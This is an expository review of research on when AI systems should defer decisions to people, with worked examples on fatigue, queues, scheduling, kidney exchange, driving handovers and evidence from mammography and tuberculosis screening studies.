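Here *p<sub>m</sub>(x)* is the model's chance of being right, so the left side is the error gap. The penalty *τ* for each review accounts for the limit on reviews, as in the threshold theorem. *V(ρ)* is the best expected result on the remaining cases, after subtracting the review penalties, if the person has already decided *ρ* of the cases. The difference between the two *V* terms is how much one more case now reduces later results through fatigue. It can be negative during the warm-up, when an extra case makes the person better at the next ones.

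Suppose two cases remain. The person has a 95% chance of being right on the next case they decide and a 70% chance on the one after that. The model has an 85% chance on the first case and a 60% chance on the second. The person is more likely than the model to be right on both cases, even if they decide the second after the first. Deferring both gives 1.65 expected right answers, but letting the model decide the first and deferring only the second gives 1.80, because the person is still fresh for the case on which the model is weaker.

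FALCON learns such a rule by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four earlier deferral methods on four image collections. Averaged over all deferral rates, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100, the lead was 0.8 points when the simulated person's accuracy stayed above 80%, and 5.0 points when it fell from over 90% to below 50% within 80 images. In these CIFAR-100 tests, every method had trained on the same pattern of human accuracy it was tested on.

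The benefit therefore depends on how quickly real people tire, but all the people in these tests were simulated. One test used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The test applied that curve to simulated people judging images of colon tissue. The 12-point decline is much smaller than those the researchers assumed for CIFAR-100, where accuracy peaked at 80–100% and fell towards 40–50%.

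The simulated people were also equally good at every image. Their accuracy depended only on how many images they had already judged, and their wrong answers were random. FALCON therefore had no human strengths or weaknesses to learn. It chose cases based on the model's likely mistakes and the best time to use the person, so the tests don't show how to combine fatigue with differences in human skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard cases probably tire people more than easy ones, and their model leaves out breaks within a session.

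A useful comparison for FALCON would be a much simpler method, a confidence threshold that becomes stricter as the person's workload grows. A manager could set this threshold from a few weeks of records. The fatigue in those records may be small. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy didn't change significantly from the first 50 images to the last 50, although the study took only about 10 minutes. CoMatch's decline beyond 18 deferred patients is also weak evidence of fatigue, because the time limit probably explains much of it.

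### Cases that wait in a queue

Many teams let cases wait when everyone is busy. If a fraud team can review 100 purchases a day and the system defers 105, the backlog grows by five a day. After 40 working days, 200 purchases are waiting, and a new one waits two days for a decision, by which time some customers will have cancelled.

Deferring one more case also delays those behind it, so its error gap has to cover the cost of the extra waiting as well as the review. The threshold should therefore rise as the queue gets longer, which fits the result in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*

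A delayed decision is less valuable even if it is just as accurate. People may also make more mistakes if they hurry through a long queue, and a deferral rule that assumes a fixed human error rate won't account for this. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out that research on learning to defer, including a 2025 paper by Lykouris and Weng on congested systems, generally takes how the person decides as given.

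### Choosing what to show

A system can also leave every decision to a person and choose only when to show extra information, such as a model's prediction. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this form of advice selective disclosure.

Let *r*<sub>0</sub>*(x)* be the person's expected error without the information and *r*<sub>1</sub>*(x)* their expected error with it. The value of the information on that case is

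$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

If the system can show the information on only some cases, it should choose those with the largest positive values. This is the same threshold rule as for deferral, except that the unaided person replaces the model and the informed person replaces the unaided person. Suppose analysts misjudge 25% of purchases from new accounts without the model's score and 15% with it. For gift purchases, they misjudge 10% without the score and 14% with it. The system should show the score for new accounts and hide it for gifts, even if showing it takes no extra time or money.

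Giacchetta and colleagues can estimate these values only if at least two people have judged each past case, one with the information and one without. Ordinary records rarely include both judgments. Their method also assumes that a person's answer depends only on the information shown for that case. The galaxy experiment calls a version of this assumption into question, and it would fail if someone ignored a prediction because the previous few had been wrong.

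Errors in the estimates can make selective disclosure worse than never showing anything, but the researchers prove a limit on the harm. Suppose the system shows information on a quarter of cases, and only where it expects error to fall by at least 8 percentage points. If its estimates are off by 10 points (root mean square), the overall error rate can be at most 3 points higher than with no disclosure.

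On benchmark datasets, selective disclosure did better than both always and never showing the information. In two studies with real participants, either the learned rule or the participants chose when the information was shown. The rule led to better results in some comparisons and similar results in others, depending on the task. A further analysis, which replaced participants' answers with the model's whenever they had seen its prediction, suggested that people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. If so, a rule could choose the right cases for advice and still lose part of the benefit because people hadn't asked for it.

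### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues offer a theory of how accurate information can make decisions worse. They split the effect of a model's advice into the value of what the person learns from it and a penalty for using the advice badly. The advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

The penalty in their model comes from correlation neglect, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an illness, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The chance is now 50%. The doctor then sees that an AI system also predicts a higher chance of illness. If the system used only the same blood test, its advice adds no information. A doctor who counts it as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. If treatment is justified only above 60%, the doctor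 wrongly treats the patient.

The best arrangement in this theory depends on how much of the model's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even people who use it imperfectly, until the model becomes so good that it should decide alone. When the overlap is moderate, a weak model's advice does harm and should be hidden, but a stronger model's advice can improve the person's decisions. When the overlap is large, the best result always comes from either the person or the model deciding alone. In all three situations the model eventually does best by itself, but only because the theory assumes that models keep improving while people never get better at using them.

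These are mathematical results, and the argument relies on earlier experiments for evidence that people neglect correlation. In one such experiment, which Amin and colleagues cite, AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. The Serengeti study partly fits the theory, because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs and wrong predictions misled people further. But nobody measured whether those participants were counting the same evidence twice or trusting the model too much. Pure deferral avoids both problems by hiding the model's answer, but the person then loses any information about the case that the answer would have added.

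## Choosing what to defer when decisions depend on each other

In a matching task, each assignment uses up a place that another patient could have had. The threshold theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the person's expected error on a case is the same whatever else the system defers. A deferral rule can therefore select the wrong patient to defer even when its assessment of each patient is correct.

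### Two patients, two places

Patients P and Q each need an appointment, and slots 1 and 2 can each take one patient. The model is right about P but badly wrong about Q in slot 2, perhaps because Q has just started a job with shifts at that time, which the receptionist knows.

| Patient | Slot 1, model's score | Slot 1, true chance | Slot 2, model's score | Slot 2, true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
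| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

If the model decides everything, it puts P in slot 1 and Q in slot 2, because its scores for that schedule add up to 1.68, against 1.65 for the other. The true expected attendance for the chosen schedule is only 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00.

Suppose the receptionist places one of the two patients. CoMatch's program keeps the pair with the highest confidence, P in slot 1, and defers Q. The receptionist knows that Q will probably miss slot 2 but has no other slot to offer, so the total is still 1.00. If the system instead puts Q in slot 1 and defers P, it still defers one patient, but the receptionist puts P in slot 2 and the total is 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65.

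Deferring both patients also gives 1.65 but takes twice the work. A bandit that tunes only the number of deferrals would measure no gain from one deferral and would choose two.

The error gap doesn't identify the right patient either. When both slots are open, the model and the receptionist would both choose slot 1 for either patient, so the gap is zero for each patient. A designer who looked for the model's mistakes would defer Q, the only patient the model is wrong about, and gain nothing.

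### Patients worth deferring only together

Write *V(S)* for the expected number of patients who attend when the person places the patients in the deferred set *S* and the model places the others first. The gain from adding patient *i* to the set is

$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)$$

When cases are independent, this gain equals the error gap of case *i*, but in a matching task it can also depend on *S*.

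For example, say there is one appointment on Monday and one on Tuesday. A model gives patient A a 0.8 chance of attending on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, and gives patient B the reverse. The true chances are the other way round, so the model books both patients on the wrong day, and the total expected attendance is 0.8. If the system defers only A, the model still books B on Tuesday, and the receptionist has only Monday left for A. Deferring only B fails in the same way. If the system defers both, the receptionist swaps them and the total rises to 1.6. A rule that scores patients one at a time would give A and B a gain of zero each, and would rank any other patient with a small positive gain above them.

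### A million possible sets

CoMatch's bandit can't practically search over sets of patients because there are too many. For 20 patients, there are 21 possible numbers to defer, from 0 to 20, but 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible sets. UCB1 has to try every option at least once, which would take almost 2,900 years at a clinic with one matching task a day. The 6,400 tasks in the CoMatch study would cover at most 0.6% of the sets. Fixing the number to defer first helps only when that number is close to 0 or 20. There are 190 ways to defer 18 of the 20 patients, but 184,756 ways to defer 10.

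The averages would also mean little. Unlike "defer 18 patients", the instruction "defer patients 3, 7 and 12" changes meaning from day to day, because different people need appointments. The system has to describe patients by features that recur, such as the three patient types in the CoMatch study. If a pool contains seven, seven and six patients of the three types, there are 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 ways to choose how many of each type to defer. A bandit could try them all, but it couldn't choose between two patients of the same type.

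### Choosing which transplants to ask about

Researchers have studied a similar problem in kidney exchange, where patients swap willing donors who are incompatible with them. If one transplant in a three-way swap falls through, the other two can't go ahead. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which oversees transplantation in the United States, estimated that about 85% of its planned exchange transplants failed in the 2019 financial year.

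Law or policy often fixes the matching algorithm a kidney exchange uses, but the exchange can ask a few medical teams beforehand whether they would accept a particular donor. *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening* (McElfresh, Sandholm and colleagues, 2020) studies which transplants to ask about. The exchange has to choose a set of transplants that affect each other, although this isn't deferral because the algorithm still makes the match. With 50 possible transplants and at most five questions, there are over two million sets to choose from.

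They prove that some questions are worth more together than separately, as with A and B. They also prove that asking an extra question can make the result worse if the algorithm maximises the planned value of the transplants without accounting for how likely they are to fail. For instance, a refusal may shorten a fairly safe chain of transplants, and the algorithm may then switch to a swap that looks more valuable but usually fails.

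Their simplest method, a greedy one, starts with no questions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the expected result. It estimates that result by simulating refusals and rerunning the matching algorithm. On 300 small random exchanges with a limit of three questions, the greedy method's result was within 0.1% of the best possible in 276 exchanges and never more than 2.8% below it.

The researchers then tested these methods on 324 real UNOS exchanges with simulated refusals. Under the more realistic of their two refusal models, choosing questions greedily improved the expected value of the match by a median of 47% over asking nothing. A more elaborate tree search achieved 45%, an earlier heuristic 12% and random questions 0%. The simple greedy method therefore worked well on these exchanges despite the worst-case theorems, although the researchers assumed they knew how likely each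 refusal was.

A clinic could use the same method to choose patients only if it could simulate its receptionist. This is harder than simulating a medical team, which answers yes or no, because a receptionist can arrange ten patients in ten places in millions of ways. Knowing the receptionist's average performance wouldn't be enough to build the simulation. *Who is a Better Matchmaker?* (2025) compared human and algorithmic assignment of judges to entries in a Harvard start-up competition. The human matches were rated 3.94 out of 5 on average and the algorithm's 3.90, with no statistically significant difference. Deferral could improve the result only if the people and the algorithm made their poor matches on different entries, and the averages don't show whether they did.

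### Letting the number vary with the task

Searches of preprints found no paper that follows up on the August 2025 proposal by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues to choose which matching decisions to defer. *ComplLLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to find complementary signals for decisions, cites CoMatch. The possible rules below are therefore inferences from the CoMatch study and from work on other tasks, and none has a published test in matching.

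The smallest change to CoMatch would be to learn a separate number of decisions to defer for each kind of task. A clinic might defer more patients when it has two receptionists on duty, or fewer when many patients compete for the same few slots. CoMatch would have to estimate the expected attendance for each possible number in each kind of task. With three kinds of task and 21 possible numbers, that makes 63 averages, which is still manageable.

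*To Defer or Not to Defer?* is a published precedent, with a threshold that depends on the time left as well as on the queue. In a matching task, however, the program would still keep its most confident pairs, so with P and Q it would defer Q whenever the number to defer was one. The rule could also misjudge a task's difficulty, because it would have to use the model's own scores, which may be wrong, to measure how close the options are.

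### Near-ties

Another possible rule is to defer groups of patients whose scores are nearly tied. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people find close scores hard to tell apart. If they are right, people will make the most mistakes on near-ties, so a near-tie alone is a poor reason to defer a decision to people.

However, mistakes between truly equal options do no harm. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that either choice is fine when accepting the model's answer and deferring it have the same expected loss, including the loss from a longer queue. The paper also covers near-ties in a system that is still learning. If the model's accuracy is a distance *γ* from the threshold, the system needs roughly 1/*γ*² observations to tell whether the accuracy is above or below it. Each wrong choice in the meantime adds a loss proportional to *γ*, so the total loss from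 learning grows roughly like 1/*γ*. A tie that is ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many observations to settle, but the total loss is only about ten times as large. The paper also proves a separate limit on the total loss that holds however close the tie is.

In a matching task, two slots can be nearly tied for one patient even when the resulting schedules differ greatly. P's chances in the two slots differ by only 0.05, but if P takes slot 1, Q has to take slot 2, and the total falls by 0.65. A designer therefore has to compare complete schedules. The model's totals for the two possible schedules, 1.68 and 1.65, are nearly tied, while the true totals are far apart. The schedule is therefore a good candidate to defer to the receptionist, provided the receptionist has information that the model lacks.

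So the rule has to estimate how much the true chances vary around the model's scores. Lykouris and Weng (2024) make a similar point about social-media posts in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Platforms commonly send people the posts whose predicted harm is near the borderline between keeping and removing. Lykouris and Weng argue that reviewing a post far from the borderline can be worth more if the harm from posts of that type varies more.

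Suppose half the posts in a local quarrel do harm of 0.2 each and the other half do good of 0.2 each. Their average effect is zero, exactly on the borderline between keeping and removing them, but keeping them all does only 0.1 of avoidable harm per post. Suppose also that one in ten posts using a certain slang term does harm of 10 and the rest do good of 4 each. Their average effect is clearly good, so the model keeps them all, and the avoidable harm is 1 per post. A reviewer who can recognise the harmful posts prevents ten times as much harm per post by reading the slang posts as by reading the quarrel posts.

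In the CoMatch study, an average pool had seven patients with the same score for the two Tuesday-afternoon places, and only the participants could see these patients' true chances. Deferring all seven and keeping both places open for them would let a person use that knowledge, whereas deferring only some could leave the best candidates with the algorithm. Deferring every tied patient would waste human time if the seven were truly alike, and a large group could take so long that the person left other patients without a slot.

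### Assignments that move other assignments

P was the right patient to defer because P's slot determined Q's. A rule could find such patients by removing each one in turn, letting the program place the others, and counting how many of the others change slots. Q moves from slot 2 to slot 1 when P is removed, but P stays in slot 1 when Q is removed, so the rule defers P. It reaches the better schedule without any records of human decisions.

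The rule can also do harm, because moving other patients can make the schedule worse. Suppose the model's scores are the same but Q's true chances are 0.10 in slot 1 and 0.78 in slot 2. The model's original schedule is now the best one, with a total of 1.68. If the system defers P, the program moves Q to slot 1, the receptionist has only slot 2 for P, and the total drops to 0.95. A rule that uses only the model's scores can't avoid this harm by treating the two situations differently, because its inputs are the same in both.

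A better version would estimate how often the scores are wrong and in which direction. The system could use past errors to generate many plausible sets of true chances, then simulate how the receptionist would place each possible group of deferred patients. It could build the group greedily, adding one patient at a time, as McElfresh and colleagues do with questions. It would miss pairs like A and B unless it also tried adding two patients at a time, and it would defer too many patients if the simulated receptionist never ran out of time.

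### Learning about patients instead of sets

A combinatorial bandit chooses a set of items in each round but learns about the items separately. For example, it might estimate how much each type of patient gains from deferral and then defer the patients with the highest estimates. Twenty items require only 20 estimates, instead of one for each of about a million possible sets. The method assumes that the value of a set follows from the values of its members in a known way. If it only adds those values up, it will miss A and B. Adding a term for every pair would catch them but require 190 more estimates.

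A contextual bandit uses features to apply what it learns from one day's patients to the next day's. Lykouris and Weng developed one for moderation queues. It estimates the loss from keeping or removing a post as a weighted sum of the post's features, and it groups posts that take about the same time to review. They proved a bound on its losses that doesn't grow with the number of post types. For a clinic, the features would have to include the state of the schedule, such as how many places remain on the patient's best day, because a weighted sum of the patient's own features would give P the same value whether or not Q needed slot 1.

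Both kinds of bandit must also handle missing outcomes. Lykouris and Weng's system learns the true harm of a post only if a person reviews it. They show that the usual optimistic bonus, like the one in UCB1, isn't enough because it doesn't account for how much a review can improve later decisions about similar posts. Their algorithm therefore sends some posts for review mainly to learn from them, with at most one such post waiting at a time. A clinic learns whether patients attended the slots they got, whoever chose them, but not whether they would have attended other slots. To find out, it would have to give some patients slots that look worse, which could lead to more missed appointments.

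### Switching control of a car

Decisions can also depend on each other over time. A driver's steering now determines which hazards lie ahead, and each change of driver demands attention. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, choose who should be in control at each moment. Their total cost over a drive of *L* steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(D_t + K_t + X_t\big)$$

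Here *D<sub>t</sub>* is the cost of the driving itself at step *t*, *K<sub>t</sub>* is the cost of having the current driver, person or machine, in control, and *X<sub>t</sub>* is the cost of any change of driver since the previous step.

Ranking moments separately is unreliable when each change of control between person and machine adds to the total loss. Suppose that, compared with the machine, a person would reduce the loss by 1.5 at each of two junctions but increase it by 0.5 on the road between them, and that each change of control adds 1. Taking over at each junction separately requires four changes, which add 4 to the loss, while the person's driving removes only 3. Staying in control from the first junction through the second requires two changes, which add 2, while the person's driving removes 2.5, for a net reduction of 0.5. The person should therefore also drive the road between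 the junctions, even though the machine drives it better.

The researchers' algorithm learns how each driver steers and how the road changes, then works backwards from the end of the drive to find the best times to switch drivers. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had learned to drive on an empty road, and the simulated person judged hazards with random errors. The person was more reliable than the machine in heavy traffic but less reliable when there was none. Over 20,000 short drives, the algorithm learned to use the machine in light traffic and the person in heavy traffic.

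With one pair of drivers, the algorithm did about as well as a standard learning method. When the same machine was paired with ten different simulated people, the algorithm did much better because it could pool what it learned about the road. A group of clinics might pool data on attendance and learn separately how each receptionist places patients.

These simulated people drove the same way however often control changed. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*. In one of their simulations, the person overlooked other cars just after taking over, and the machine always overlooked stones. A system that had trained the machine separately handed control to the person to avoid a stone, and the person steered dangerously close to a car. A system that kept training the machine and the switching rule together, while the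 person and the machine took turns driving, learned to avoid this and incurred lower penalties. How risky a handover was depended on what was on the road at that moment, which recordings of the person driving alone couldn't have shown.

Both papers use programs with known weaknesses in place of people. The results show that the methods can find good switches when such weaknesses exist, but they don't show how much real drivers would gain.

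### Narrowing a person's choices

A system can also restrict the options at each step and let a person choose among them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,600 people recruited through Prolific, who played 16,000 rounds of a forest fire game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring healthy tiles.

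An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The player could choose only tiles whose score, after a small random boost, was within *ε* of the best:

$$\tilde q(a) + W \ge \tilde q(a_{\text{best}}) - \varepsilon$$

Here *q̃(a)* is the score of tile *a* and *W* is the boost. The player could choose any burning tile when *ε* = 1, but usually only the AI agent's top choice when *ε* = 0.

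This is close to a near-tie rule. When one tile was clearly best, the AI agent in effect made the decision, and when several had similar scores, the player chose among them. If the agent's scores are accurate, the player can't make a very bad choice.

At the best value of *ε*, players earned 29.65% more than people who played without restrictions and 2.31% more than the AI agent alone. The gain over unrestricted players is large mainly because the agent was much better at the game than they were. The evidence for complementarity is the small gain over the agent, which the researchers report was statistically significant for values of *ε* between 0.08 and 0.12. But they seem to have picked the best value using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. Testing a new group of players at a value chosen beforehand would give a fairer estimate.

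The study still tunes one number for all situations, as CoMatch does. Straitouri and colleagues mention using a separate *ε* for each state of the game as future work. But even with one *ε*, the number of options a player gets varies with the state, so *ε* can control which decisions people make as well as how many.

Finding a good value of *ε* is easier than finding a good set of patients, even though *ε* has infinitely many possible values and there are only a million sets. The researchers prove that a small change in *ε* changes the average result only slightly, so their bandit can test the middle of each interval, discard intervals that do badly, and divide the rest in half. A small change to the set of patients, however, can change the result a lot. For example, deferring Q instead of P lowers the total from 1.65 to 1.00.

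A clinic could adapt the idea by offering the receptionist several complete schedules whose total scores are close to the best. With P and Q, it would offer both schedules, and the receptionist would pick the one worth 1.65. This is untested, and it would be harder with 20 patients, because there are about 2.4 quadrillion ways to put them in ten slots with two places each. In the CoMatch study, swapping two patients of the same type didn't change the algorithm's total. A list of the best-scoring schedules could therefore contain thousands of ties, and the system would need another way to choose which few to show.

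## Evidence from medical screening

In cancer screening, deferring one mammogram to a radiologist doesn't use up a place that another woman needs, so a deferral rule can treat each case separately. Hospitals also keep records of what radiologists decided and which patients turned out to be ill. Researchers have simulated a deferral rule on these records, run a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, and had radiologists read X-rays with and without a model's advice. The trial changed how much human reading each mammogram received, but it never left a decision to the model.

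### How CoDoC decides when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral rule that a hospital can add to a finished diagnostic model. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model, so CoDoC uses only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case.

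The designer chooses a weight *λ* for sensitivity, the share of ill people who get flagged, and gives the remaining 1 − *λ* to specificity, the share of healthy people who get cleared. Write *z* for the model's score, *h* = 1 if the clinician flags the patient and *y* = 1 if the patient is ill. Below the model's cut-off, the model would clear the patient. Deferral can then help only by catching an illness and do harm only by raising a false alarm, so the best rule defers when

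$$\lambda\,P(z,\,h=1\mid y=1) \;>\; (1-\lambda)\,P(z,\,h=1\mid y=0)$$

Above the cut-off, the model would flag the patient, and deferral helps when the clinician clears someone healthy:

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(z,\,h=0\mid y=0) \;>\; \lambda\,P(z,\,h=0\mid y=1)$$

Suppose *λ* is 0.1. In a band of scores just below the cut-off, radiologists would catch 1.2% of all cancers and wrongly recall 0.09% of all healthy women. Deferring the band gains 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 and loses 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.08, so the system defers it. If radiologists wrongly recalled 0.2% of healthy women instead, the loss would be 0.18 and the system would leave the band to the model.

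CoDoC is therefore an error-gap rule with the model's score as its only input. It can leave a band of uncertain cases to the model if clinicians do worse than the model on them, but it can't distinguish two patients with the same score.

Leibig and colleagues set their thresholds by trying many pairs on past cases, but with few cancers on record, many pairs tie for the best result. CoDoC instead uses kernel density estimation, which spreads each past case over nearby scores, and defers wherever the smoothed curves indicate that the clinician would do better.

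### Replaying British and American mammograms

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, where double reading is standard. Within 39 months, 414 of the women had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer.

| Who decides | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
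| CoDoC with two readers, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC's best result is for two readers, in the version with fewer false alarms. It caught a larger share of cancers and cleared a larger share of healthy women than either the model or the readers alone. It also cut human work from 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7, so roughly a third of the women still had the usual double reading. If the system had picked that third at random, it would have caught about 65.8% of cancers and cleared about 94.6% of healthy women. Choosing by score added more than 2 percentage points to each figure at about the same workload.

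The improvement over ordinary double reading is smaller, with about 200 fewer false alarms among some 25,400 healthy women and nearly the same number of cancers caught. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in false alarms as 25%, but the figures in its results table imply about 21%.

The other settings involve trade-offs. When set to find more cancers and used with two readers, CoDoC catches about 14 more cancers than double reading but raises about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still count this as an improvement because they treat specificity as no worse if it falls by less than 5 percentage points. A drop of 5 points would mean almost 1,300 extra false alarms, more than double reading produced in total.

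The paper's claim that CoDoC with a single reader is more accurate than double reading, while using only 15% of one reader's workload, depends on the same margin. According to the table, that version raises about 100 fewer false alarms but misses about 13 more cancers, a trade-off that a screening programme might reasonably reject.

Two American tests gave similar results. At NYU Langone Health, CoDoC caught as many cancers as a single radiologist and cleared 90.9% of healthy women, up from 84.5%, with 53% fewer readings. But the percentages imply that the test set had only about 30 cancers and that CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

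Radiologists at a community screening centre caught 50.0% of cancers and cleared 88.0% of healthy women. The model had not been trained on the centre's patients. At one setting, CoDoC caught 56.9% of cancers, with slightly more false alarms than the radiologists. At another, it matched their 50.0% and cleared 91.2% of healthy women. The researchers had fitted the deferral rule to other women from the centre, so a hospital would need some local records to repeat these results.

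CoDoC's smoothing helped only when data were scarce. With many past cases, CoDoC and a threshold sweep gave nearly identical results, but CoDoC did better at NYU, where it had just 26 cancers to learn from.

### Tuberculosis systems that gained nothing

Dvijotham and colleagues also used existing chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, half to fit the rule and half to test it. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had read every X-ray, and a laboratory test of sputum determined who had tuberculosis. The radiologists flagged 89.4% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 62.4% of those without it.

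| AI system | Alone: flagged / cleared | With CoDoC: flagged / cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC cleared significantly more people without tuberculosis, and radiologists had to read only about one X-ray in three or four. The last two systems were already much better than the radiologists, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit from deferral. When deferral cleared more people, it also missed more cases of tuberculosis.

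The researchers then checked whether a better rule could have helped. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still hardly improved on either of the two strongest systems alone. They conclude in the abstract that "no deferral strategy" could have achieved a significant improvement, but they checked only strategies based on the confidence score. A rule that also used features of the X-ray might still find cases that radiologists read better. Any hospital with similar records can run this check before it pays for a deferral system.

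All these results assume that radiologists would read a set of deferred scans as accurately as they read the same scans in ordinary work. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical" when it announced the study. Google funded the study and employed most of its authors.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in live screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

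In the AI group, a model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). Because a radiologist read every mammogram and the model decided none, the deferral rate was 100% in both groups. The trial used the scores to allocate second readings, much as Raghu and colleagues reallocated doctors' grades among eye photographs.

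| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That leaves about 1.1 readings per mammogram, so roughly one in eight had a second reading. Some accounts of the trial give lower detection rates with AI than these because they use an interim analysis. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, that analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

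Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the interval cancer rate with AI support was at most 20% higher than without it, and the trial showed this. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI support reduces later diagnoses, although the news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction.

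The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The rest of the extra cancers might have surfaced at a later screening or might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up can't show which.

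The trial also cannot show how well the score chose which mammograms needed a second reader, because the AI group received two changes at once. The model also marked suspicious areas on the images, as Lund University notes. Removing the second reader from most mammograms is unlikely to find more cancers by itself, so the extra detections more likely came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at mammograms with high scores. A good choice of mammograms for double reading may have prevented missed cancers among those read only once. Measuring this would require a third group with the same marks and the same number of second readings, but with the second readings assigned at random.

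### Radiologists with and without advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, separated the effect of advice from that of delegation. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI model's predictions, or with both. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen the X-ray and the history, as the correct answer.

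Some radiologists read different patients under each condition. Others read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks in between so they would forget their earlier readings. A third group read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

The AI model's predictions were closer to the specialists' assessments than those of 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists the predictions moved their answers towards the model's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the model predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to the clinical history, which the model wasn't given, reduced radiologists' average error by 4%.

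Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they neglected its overlap with their own, as in the theory by Amin and colleagues. In the model that best fitted their answers,

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.88\,\log(\text{own odds}) + 0.26\,\log(\text{AI's factor})$$

The AI's factor is how much its prediction should multiply the odds if its evidence is entirely new. Suppose a radiologist sees a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1:4, and the AI's factor is 4. The formula gives about 30%. The right answer would be 50% if the AI's evidence were all new, but 20% if it only repeated what the radiologist had already seen. In the second case, the advice would have moved the radiologist away from the right answer.

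The researchers then calculated which patients should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI. They used the AI's score, a cost of $10 per human reading and a range of dollar costs for a missed disease. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is so costly that the cost of human time hardly matters, radiologists should decide only 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with a radiologist reading every case alone, dividing the cases this way reduces errors and saves $4.90 of human time per case.

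Radiologists did better than the AI mainly where the AI was unsure, so the calculated policy resembles an ordinary confidence rule. No radiologist worked under the policy. The researchers used existing readings both to choose the policy and to measure its benefit, so the benefit is probably somewhat overstated. They also note that knowing how the system assigned a case may change radiologists' expectations about it.

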